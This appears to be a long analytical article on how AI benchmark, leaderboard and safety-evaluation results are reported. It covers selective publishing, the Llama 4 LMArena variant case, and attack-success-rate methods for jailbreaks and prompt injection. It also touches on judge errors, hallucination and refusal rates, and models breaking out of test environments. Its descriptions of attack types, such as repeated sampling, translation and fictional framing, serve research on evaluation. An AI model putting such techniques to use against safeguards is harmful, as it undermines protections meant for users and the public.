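Anthropic and Meta both score Opus 5 above GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, but Meta's scores are about twice as high as Anthropic's. Anthropic reports 31.4% for its newer Fable 5.1, so a reader who compared that figure with Meta's score for Opus 5 would conclude that the newer model was far worse. Marie suspects that the companies' results differ because of the benchmark's version, scaffold, tools, budget or scoring, but the tables alone don't show which.

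Some of the November comparisons specified more of the test conditions. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, which compares it on a robotics benchmark with other frontier models that ran in the same scaffold. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* gives Fable's score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, along with its effort setting, "xhigh". An effort label helps a reader request the same setting, but it doesn't specify the prompt, the tools or how many tokens the model used.

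### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

SWE-bench publishes two kinds of ranking. The full leaderboard accepts any system, including ones that make several attempts and review them. The "bash only" table lists results for models run in the same minimal scaffold, whose only tool is a bash shell.

Epoch recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading commercial one, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, for measuring what the best systems can do. That seems right, but each approach has weaknesses. A minimal scaffold may suit some models better than others, particularly if a developer has trained its model to work with its own tools. Epoch also found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, so a minimal one might exaggerate the gap between them and the best models. Tuning a scaffold for each model risks fitting it to the benchmark's tasks, and it rewards the company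 that puts the most effort into tuning.

Suppose model A scores 62% in the standard scaffold and 72% in its own, while model B scores 66% and 69%. B leads in the standard scaffold, and A leads when each model uses its own. Someone building a new product around one of the models would care more about the standard-scaffold scores, while someone buying the finished product would care more about the scores with each model's own scaffold. A safety evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs the best scaffold available, because a determined user could build one too. A low score in a weak scaffold may only show that the scaffold is weak.

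Publishing both scores also shows how much of the result comes from the scaffold. SWE-agent, an early scaffold for programming, raised the score of an unchanged GPT-4 Turbo by 10.7 points, according to Marie. Companies often change the model and the scaffold together, which makes it impossible to separate their effects. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the existing product, but OpenAI had also updated the scaffold.

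OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, while noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside measurement of 63%. Engadget cautions that systems on this benchmark don't all have the same configuration, and that features such as persistent memory can change the result. Such features may explain much of the difference between the two scores, but only a test of the same model with and without them could show how much.

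## Choosing which results to publish

A developer who tests a model many times, or in several configurations, gets a range of scores and usually publishes one of them. Picking a score at random would help some models and hurt others, but picking the highest gives the model an advantage that grows with the number of scores to choose from.

### What the best of ten is worth

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each able to answer 70% of a large pool of questions, and tests each version on its own random sample of 500 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so a developer who publishes only the highest score can expect to report about 73% for a model whose true accuracy is 70%.

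| Scores to choose from | Expected maximum, in standard errors above the mean | Gain on this test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 points |

The first few extra scores are worth the most. Each score is also a correct record of a real test, so checking the published one against its log would turn up nothing wrong. (Hyundai and Kia's favourable coastdown runs worked in much the same way, as does reporting only the strongest of several attacks on a model's safeguards.)

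In practice the gain is usually smaller, because developers tend to use the same 500 questions every time. An easy set of questions raises all ten scores together, so it doesn't add to the gain from picking the highest. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For example, a model might always get 300 of the questions right, always get 100 wrong and have an even chance on each of the other 100. It still averages 70%, but only its results on those last 100 questions vary between runs, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25) / 500, or 1 point. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.76, and the best of ten runs gains about 1.5 points instead of 3.2.

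Selection can also find a model that really is better. Suppose the true accuracies of the ten versions have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise in their scores also has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will then be about 4.4 points above the average, and on average half of that lead is real. If the developer tests the winner again on fresh questions, its lead should shrink to about 2.2 points. Choosing the best version is therefore reasonable, but publishing the score used to choose it introduces bias.

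### Llama 4

Arena, formerly called LMArena and originally an academic project called Chatbot Arena, runs a website where people type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time.

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two models with downloadable weights, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which put that version in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Meta had released a different version of Maverick. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), which credits TechCrunch with the discovery, reported that Meta's materials described the experimental version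 as "optimized for conversationality". The programmer Simon Willison complained to The Verge that he couldn't even use the model that had earned the score.

LMArena responded within days. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised. It also published more than 2,000 of that version's contests and added the released version to the site. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. That version fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for these features. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April.

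A drop of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in quality. The Decoder notes that the gaps between models were often marginal, and that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, on an index that doesn't depend on one site's voters.

Meta did not deny using a custom version. Its spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge added that the submission did not explicitly break LMArena's rules. Meta did deny a different accusation. An anonymous post, quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, alleged that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the model's training. The post alone is weak evidence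 for such a serious charge, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that it was "simply not true". He blamed the uneven quality that users saw on early problems with the software running the models.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Meta had acknowledged only one custom version on one leaderboard.

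LeCun was senior enough to have heard what happened, but he may not have seen it himself. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving to start his own company, and he criticised Meta's strategy in the same interview. He doesn't identify the other benchmarks or versions in his quoted remarks. Fortune (2026) later wrote that Meta had admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores in particular areas, which again goes further than the company's April 2025 statements.

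It is well established that a custom version earned the 1417 score and that the released model ranked far lower. It is plausible that Meta switched versions on other benchmarks too, but the evidence is mainly LeCun's account. Meta did disclose the LMArena version, though only in a phrase that most readers missed. There are no public records of how it chose that version or what other scores it had seen.

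### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went well beyond one model. They combined several sources covering 2 million LMArena contests, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. To find models that companies were testing in secret, they also automatically collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' replies about their identity.

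Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in March alone, just before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, Google had ten variants on the main leaderboard and Amazon had seven. Singh and colleagues found none from academic labs. A model's reply about who made it isn't always reliable, but LMArena did not dispute the counts in its response.

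Companies did not have to publish the private variants' scores, so they could test many and release only the best. Singh and colleagues point out that this breaks an assumption of LMArena's rating method, that each rating is an unbiased sample of a model's skill. They could not show how much any company had gained without the private scores, so they estimated the effect in two other ways.

One was a simulation of variants with an average rating of 1200. The paper gives two results for it that are hard to reconcile. The summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the description of the simulation reports about 50 points from 20. More variants can't produce a smaller gain if everything else is the same. Based on the table above, the variants' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second.

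The other was an experiment on the real site. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. Those versions got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

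LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected most of this. LMArena's main objections were:

- The 100 points came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. By LMArena's own analysis, the gain is around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.
- The ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise.
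- Any larger gain has to come from a better model, and helping developers find their best model is what a good benchmark should do.
- Every provider could test private variants if the site had capacity, under a policy published in March 2024. LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, counting image models.

LMArena seems to be right that the 100-point figure was not measured. Its own estimate of 11 points also looks credible for the gain from luck alone. The best of 50 variants gains 2.25 standard errors on average, so an 11-point gain implies a standard error of about 5 points per variant. That is close to what the site's published margins suggest for a model with a few thousand votes.

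The point about overlapping intervals is much weaker, because a company that picks the highest of several ratings is exploiting noise. Two identical copies that land four places apart are good evidence of that noise.

The two sides disagree about the size of the effect mostly because they measure different things. LMArena's figure assumes that the variants are equally good, but a company's variants usually differ. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two candidates is roughly what we would expect if ratings had a standard deviation of 34 points, though a single pair is weak evidence. If the differences are real, picking the best variant produces a model that voters prefer, as LMArena argues. But the Llama 4 case shows that a company can please voters with one version and release another. A company that tests 27 variants also has an advantage over one that tests a single model, even if the winner's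 rating is accurate.

Only 11 points separated 9th place from 22nd in Arena's October 2026 ranking, as printed in IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was 9th with 1494 points, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max was 22nd with 1483. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 votes from an older set of Arena's data changed which model came first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

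Private testing also gives companies data. With three variants on the site instead of one, the share of prompts Cohere could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues then trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of site data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. The objection is fair, but Singh and colleagues report that Arena-Hard results correlate closely with the site's.

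One dispute was about which models count as open. LMArena said the paper put open models' share of the site's data at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, such as Llama. Together these come to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the data if both groups are counted as open.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Cohere competes on the leaderboard. LMArena has since become a business that sells evaluations to AI labs, including ones it ranks. In January 2026, it reported annualised revenue of over $30 million from these sales (LMArena, 2026).

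### What LMArena changed

Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a provider could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. LMArena instead promised to mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes, if its provider had tested more than ten variants at once. By September 2025, LMArena was also keeping a public log of changes to its methods.

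The rules that Arena published in April 2026 go further. A provider that wants a rating for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. This rule would have dealt with the Llama 4 problem. Any model that a provider tested anonymously before release now gets a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes, no matter how many variants the provider tested. Arena also lists the models it has retired, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

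Collecting new votes is a good way to correct for luck, but Arena does not specify whether it discards the earlier ones. If it combines the old and new votes, a score inflated by 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be inflated by about 5.5 points after 3,000 more. Providers can also still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any they like, so readers of the leaderboard can't tell whether a model was the only variant tested or the best of 27.

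### Runs, versions, benchmarks and formulas

A developer can select at four different points, and testing the model again will expose only some of them.

| What the developer selected | What an outside retest would probably find | What would reveal the selection |
|---|---|---|
| The run | A somewhat lower score | The number of runs and the score of each |
| The model version | A lower score, if the tester only has the released version | The exact version behind each score, and how many versions the developer tested |
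| The benchmark | The same score | A list of every benchmark the developer ran |
| The formula | The same score, if the tester uses the same formula | Saved answers with the grade for each question |

In the notes to the benchmark table in *Llama 4*, Meta states that it used a temperature of zero, did not use majority voting, and averaged several runs on the noisier tests. These details about the runs are useful, but Meta does not state there which version of the model produced each score, and LeCun's accusation is about that choice.

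Selecting benchmarks is probably the hardest of these to catch, because an outsider who checked the published answers would confirm every score. Suppose two models each take 20 different tests of 500 questions, and both have a true accuracy of 70% on every test. The first model will lead on about ten of them by luck. If its developer publishes only those ten, the model appears to win on every test, by an average of about 2.3 percentage points.

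A full list of the tests a developer ran would expose selective reporting, but outsiders can't tell whether a list is complete unless the developer committed to it beforehand. Comparing a release with the previous one helps a little, because readers can see which benchmarks have disappeared and ask why. Sometimes there is a good reason, as when OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because of its faulty tests.

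These choices also multiply. Three runs of three versions, scored with two formulas, give a developer 18 scores for a single benchmark. If the scores were independent, the highest would be about 1.8 standard errors above the mean, or 3.7 points on the 500-question test. In practice they would be correlated, particularly when the two formulas are applied to the same answers, so choosing the highest would add less. Publishing all 18 is a good idea because readers need to know how many scores there were and how correlated they were to estimate the gain.

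## Attack success rate

Attack success rate (ASR) measures how well a model's safeguards resist attacks. A tester attacks the model with each harmful goal on a list in mind and reports the share of goals for which a judge decides that the attack succeeded. Researchers use ASR to compare attacks, and developers use it to argue that a new model is safer than the last one. ASR leaves open all the same choices as capability benchmarks, but the people who publish it don't all want a high score, because researchers presenting a new attack benefit from a high rate and the model's developer benefits from a low one.

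### Goals and attempts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025) that attack success rate usually means the share of goals achieved at least once, although its name suggests the share of attacks that work. If a tester makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeds exactly once on 80 of them, the attack success rate is 80%, even though only 1.6% of the attempts (80 of 5,000) worked.

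Some studies do count attempts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. (An indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email.) They divide successes by attempts, but they also give the number of goals that attackers reached at least once:

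| Model | Successful attempts | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 (35%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Claude on the first count and just under three times as vulnerable on the second. (It also faced more attempts, about 19,600 against 12,000, which helps attackers reach more goals.)

Even a rate per attempt depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants made 271,588 attempts, saw the model's reply each time, and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the attempts or 12.8% of the submissions. The first figure counts unsubmitted successes as failures, and the second leaves out most of the obvious failures. The rates for an earlier competition vary even more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts (3.4%).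 Its table gives an overall rate of 12.7%, apparently because it divides by user sessions. Attackers succeeded on 100% of the target behaviours.

### What the number estimates

To know what an attack success rate estimates, a reader needs four things:

- The threat model, which sets out what the attacker can see, change and spend. In the 2025 competition, attacks through the chat window succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in a newer model.
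- The goal set, which is the list of harmful requests and the wider population they stand for.
- The judge, and the definition of success it is supposed to apply.
- The aggregation, first across the attempts at each goal and then across goals. Published papers use even the label "Top-1" in two ways. It can mean that at least one version of the attack worked on a goal, or it can mean the success rate of the single best version across all goals.

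If two rates differ in any of these, they may measure different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A larger trial would reduce noise but wouldn't make the two survival rates comparable.

For tracking progress, the effort needed to find an attack can be more informative than a success rate. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* discusses universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that reliably get a model to help with a whole harmful process when it would normally refuse. Testers have found ways past the safeguards of every frontier model, so the success rate across models is 100%, even though the attacks have become much harder to find.

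### The best of 392 against one

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an established rival on the same model. Huang's team drew 392 responses to each request when testing their own method, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and judged only that response. They judged the rival method on a single response to each request.

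An attack that works on only 1% of responses has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. The comparison gave the rival attack fewer tries, so it can't show which attack is better. A fairer test would have given the rival 392 tries too, which was feasible because its search had already produced 500 versions of each attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the extra tries. On the larger of two chat models, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under almost every setting. Taking the best of 49 responses gave a much higher success rate, but mainly when the settings made the model's output more random.

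The best of 49 can rise while the average stays the same. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. Its average and its best of 49 are both 20%. If it instead complies with each of the 100 requests 20% of the time, the average is still 20%, but the best of 49 is practically 100%. Making a model's output more random moves it from the first case towards the second.

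This suggests a simple baseline of sending the unaltered request repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attacks, sent each one to the smaller chat model 50 times with highly random sampling, and got a success rate of 0.83. In the original comparison, the best attack scored 0.88 on that model with a similar number of tries, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable. Still, a score of 0.6 after 50 tries is not evidence that an attack works better than sending the unaltered request 50 times.

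Chu and colleagues had reported a baseline too, but it gave the unaltered requests only one try each.

### Requests that aren't harmful

On the single-try baseline, models complied with 31% to 52% of the same 160 requests, and with 80% to 94% of those in some categories. Either the models had hardly any safeguards, or many of the requests were fine to answer.

Chouldechova and colleagues found many requests of the second kind. One in the adult-content category asks how the subscription model of adult websites works, which no reasonable reading of a company's policy forbids. They also checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Answering would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline. Several only ask whether the model *can* do something the policy prohibits.

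Chu and colleagues concluded that attacks on OpenAI's models were most successful in this category, with rates above 0.80. Many of these successes may be models answering questions they were allowed to answer. Comparisons between categories are doubtful even when all the requests are harmful, because nobody has checked that requests in different categories are equally hard to get past a model.

### When the judge is wrong

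A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and they push the score in opposite directions. Let *a* be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one response per goal:

Expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores from the same judge. Half of the attacks on each system really succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both:

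| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge is more likely to flag its responses. Reporting the judge's two error rates would reveal this, but reporting its accuracy would not. Rearranging the formula gives a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which is 0.50 for both systems. This correction requires measuring the error rates separately for each system, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers rarely do this.

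Changing the judge has changed the results of real comparisons. In one, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. OpenAI also tested its own models against a competitor's, Claude. In one jailbreak scenario, correcting for the automatic grader's errors improved the Claude models' results, and OpenAI found that they matched o3.

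*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used AI judges with human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This sounds worse than it is, because the humans labelled only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out the plain refusals, which are the easy cases. But the flagged responses are the ones that make up an attack success rate, and the humans found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper seems to print this percentage and its complement the wrong way round.)

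The paper then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful. In one example, the attack with the highest rate before this correction had the lowest rate after it. That attack draws a very large number of responses, giving the judge more chances to wrongly flag a harmless one. The correction may be too large, though. If five responses to the same request are flagged and each has a 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71% (assuming independence), but the correction uses 22%.

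### One attack, three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues varied the judge and the attempt budget in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). They ran eight types of attack against three small open models, using the same 50 requests each time, and had three judges assess the responses. The first counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model that scored how specific and convincing the response was.

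These were the results for three of the attack types, out of 150 combinations of request and model:

| Attack type | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional framing | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The first two judges rated translation the most successful of the eight types, while the third rated it the least successful. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. The classifier scored the other two types far lower than the language model did, so it was not simply a milder version of the language model.

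They also changed the attempt budget for two attack types on one model. At first, the fictional framing got one response per request, while an attack that rewords the request got up to 25, spread over five searches. Rewording had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When each attack got at most five responses, and rewording got only one search, rewording's success rate fell to 16% and the fictional framing's rose to 66%. The number of responses and the structure of the search changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

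In a third test, they sent one model the 50 unaltered requests 100 times each, at a common default sampling setting. The three judges put the success rate at 100%, 80% and 50%, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent. This is a reason for caution about the 0.83 that Chouldechova and colleagues got from repeated requests, since their more random setting probably produced more incoherent text. Still, the 42% suggests that repeating requests has a real effect, because the model refused all 50 when asked once.

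False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 50 independent tries per goal would lead it to count 39.5% of goals as successes, even if the model never gave a harmful response.

The study covers only three models, all far from the frontier, and the researchers ran the full set only once, so they don't claim that any difference is statistically significant. Nobody has checked the language-model judge against human labels in this setting, and the same model helped construct some of the attacks, so the 2.7% can't be taken as the true rate. But a 93-point gap between judges is hard to attribute to chance, and the reversed ranking is at least a good reason to ask for the attempt budget.

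### Variation across attack settings

Most attacks have settings of their own, such as the number of rounds or the template, and a paper's headline usually comes from one combination. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, from May 2026, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose two measures to publish beside it:

- The variant sensitivity measure is (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR, over all the settings tested. It is zero if every setting works equally well and close to one if only a few work at all.
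- Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded.

They tested two attack types with 100 requests. These are the results for one of their models:

| Attack type | Settings | Best | Mean | Sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated refinement | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Encoding | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |

The best rate thus overstates how well a typical setting works and understates how many requests are vulnerable to at least one setting. It is arguably still the right rate to report, because a real attacker would use the best setting. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal agree that it should stay, but argue that a real attacker could also try several settings, and the best rate doesn't measure how often that would succeed.

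Both measures depend on which settings the researchers include. In the encoding test, the six settings with the highest success rates averaged 65.7%, and the sensitivity for those six alone would be 0.19 instead of 0.80. A researcher could therefore make an attack look erratic by testing many settings that are unlikely to work, or dependable by leaving them out. Adding settings can raise union coverage but never lower it. Some of the increase from 81% to 100% may come from having 36 tries instead of one, and repeating the best setting 36 times would show how much.

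By the paper's definition, those six settings changed none of the letters in the request, so the encoding attack worked best with settings that left the text unencoded. Without a success rate for unaltered requests, readers can't tell how much of the 81% was due to the attack.

### Rates with and without the attack

The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, does include such a rate. Maple, Yucel and colleagues published the first full results in October 2026, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first as they were and then under attack, and had the same judge assess both sets of responses. Across 11 attacks, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons calls the difference of 7.57 points the resilience gap. (Its attack success rate counts responses, not goals, so it isn't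 comparable with most of the rates above.)

The pairing shows things that the attack rate alone would hide:

| Category | Unaltered requests | Under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Models under attack were about equally unsafe on violent crimes and sexual content. The attacks caused nearly all of the unsafe behavior on violent crimes but none of it on sexual content.

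Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand the altered requests, or answered in a form that the judge couldn't read. The benchmark can't yet distinguish these explanations, and only the first is a sign of good safeguards. The average also hides a difference by model size. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero.

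The judge is also a source of error here. Against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. By the formula above, a judge with those error rates would give a perfectly safe model a score of 37.9%. The published scores were 11.08% and 18.65%, so the error rates can't hold across the whole run, probably because the 859 responses used to check the judge were harder than average. Nobody can therefore use those error rates to correct the published scores, and the 7.57-point gap is small enough that a change in judge error between the two conditions could matter.

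MLCommons warns against comparing the result with the 19.8-point gap in an earlier version, because the models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed. It also reports that it could not always reproduce the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks, partly because there is no standard definition of a successful jailbreak.

### Who gains from which number

The same open choices can serve either side:

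| Choice | Raises the rate | Lowers the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Best of hundreds | One try |
| Denominator | Goals | Attempts |
| Judge | Counts anything that isn't a refusal | Requires specific, usable help |
| Goals | Mild requests | Flagrant requests that models nearly always refuse |
| Attack | Tuned on the model being tested | Old and well known |

There are documented cases of attack researchers choosing which results to feature based on the scores, but they mostly do so openly. Some papers headline the highest success rate from several attack settings, and they often print the others in a table. MLCommons also picked the settings with the highest success rates, with good reason, since a weak attack would make every model look safer than it is. It chose them using a separate set of requests, which is the usual safeguard, but one of the three models it used for tuning was also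 one of the eight it tested. MLCommons disclosed this and warned that the gap reported for that model may be too large.

The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 unfairly favoured the people who published it. But they described both procedures clearly enough for Chouldechova and colleagues to work out the difference, and there is no evidence that they calculated a fairer version and withheld it. None of these studies documents an author trying several judges and reporting only the highest score. That would be easy to do, and readers could not detect it, because papers often define the rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from their published code, as Chouldechova and colleagues found.

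Developers advertise low attack success rates. Anthropic described Mythos 5's result on an outside prompt-injection benchmark as the lowest, and therefore the best, so far. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither statement is evidence that the developer calculated rates selectively, though that is possible.

Attack success rates can vary widely with the setting, the safeguards and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a prompt-injection attack failed in all 200 attempts (a 0% success rate) in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With the safeguards on, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.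 Anthropic published all four figures, but a developer could publish only the 0% and still be reporting a real result.

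## Refusal, hallucination and misbehaviour rates

Developers also publish rates for how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it, such as how often it states something false or breaks out of its test environment. The choice of denominator matters even more for these rates, and for false statements it can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Three hallucination rates

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Suppose two models each get 100 factual questions and may decline to answer. Model A answers 90 correctly and 9 incorrectly, and declines 1. Model B answers 30 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines 50.

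| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 9 of 100 (9%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Questions attempted | 9 of 99 (9%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Questions not answered correctly | 9 of 10 (90%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

False answers as a share of all questions give the chance that a user who asks a question gets a false answer. As a share of attempted questions, they give the chance that an answer from the model is false. Dividing by the questions not answered correctly measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Model B is much better at declining to answer in those cases, but a user who put the same questions to both models would get more than twice as many false answers from B. Model A's 90% is also based on only ten questions.

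SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its main measures are the share correct among all questions, the share correct among attempted questions, and the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.90 for model A and 0.40 for model B. In September 2025 OpenAI used the same test to report wrong answers as a share of all questions, which was 75% for o4-mini and 26% for a small version of GPT-5. The GPT-5 model declined 52% of the questions and o4-mini 1%. The GPT-5 model also has the lower rate when wrong answers are counted as a share of attempted questions (54% against 76%) or of questions not answered correctly (33% against 99%), so the choice of denominator doesn't change the order here.

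AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, calculates its hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by all responses that weren't correct. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, had the highest accuracy on it, about 54%, and a hallucination rate of 88%. This means it gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46% of questions, or about 40% of all questions. Artificial Analysis's main index adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, which gives model A 81 and model B 10. The size of the penalty is also a choice, but A would score higher than B with any penalty because it has more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

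Hallucination rates can be calculated per claim or per response, and the two differ more as answers get longer. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported both the share of individual claims that contained an error and the share of responses with at least one major error. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, a response with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error (assuming errors are independent). A model that makes more claims per response will therefore have a higher error rate per response, even if its error rate per claim is the same.

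### What counts as a refusal

Models often do something between refusing and complying. A model given 100 harmful requests might flatly decline 70, decline 15 but offer safe help on the same subject, partly comply with 10, and fully comply with 5.

| What counts as a refusal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| A flat refusal | 70% |
| A flat refusal or a safe redirection | 85% |
| Anything short of full compliance | 95% |

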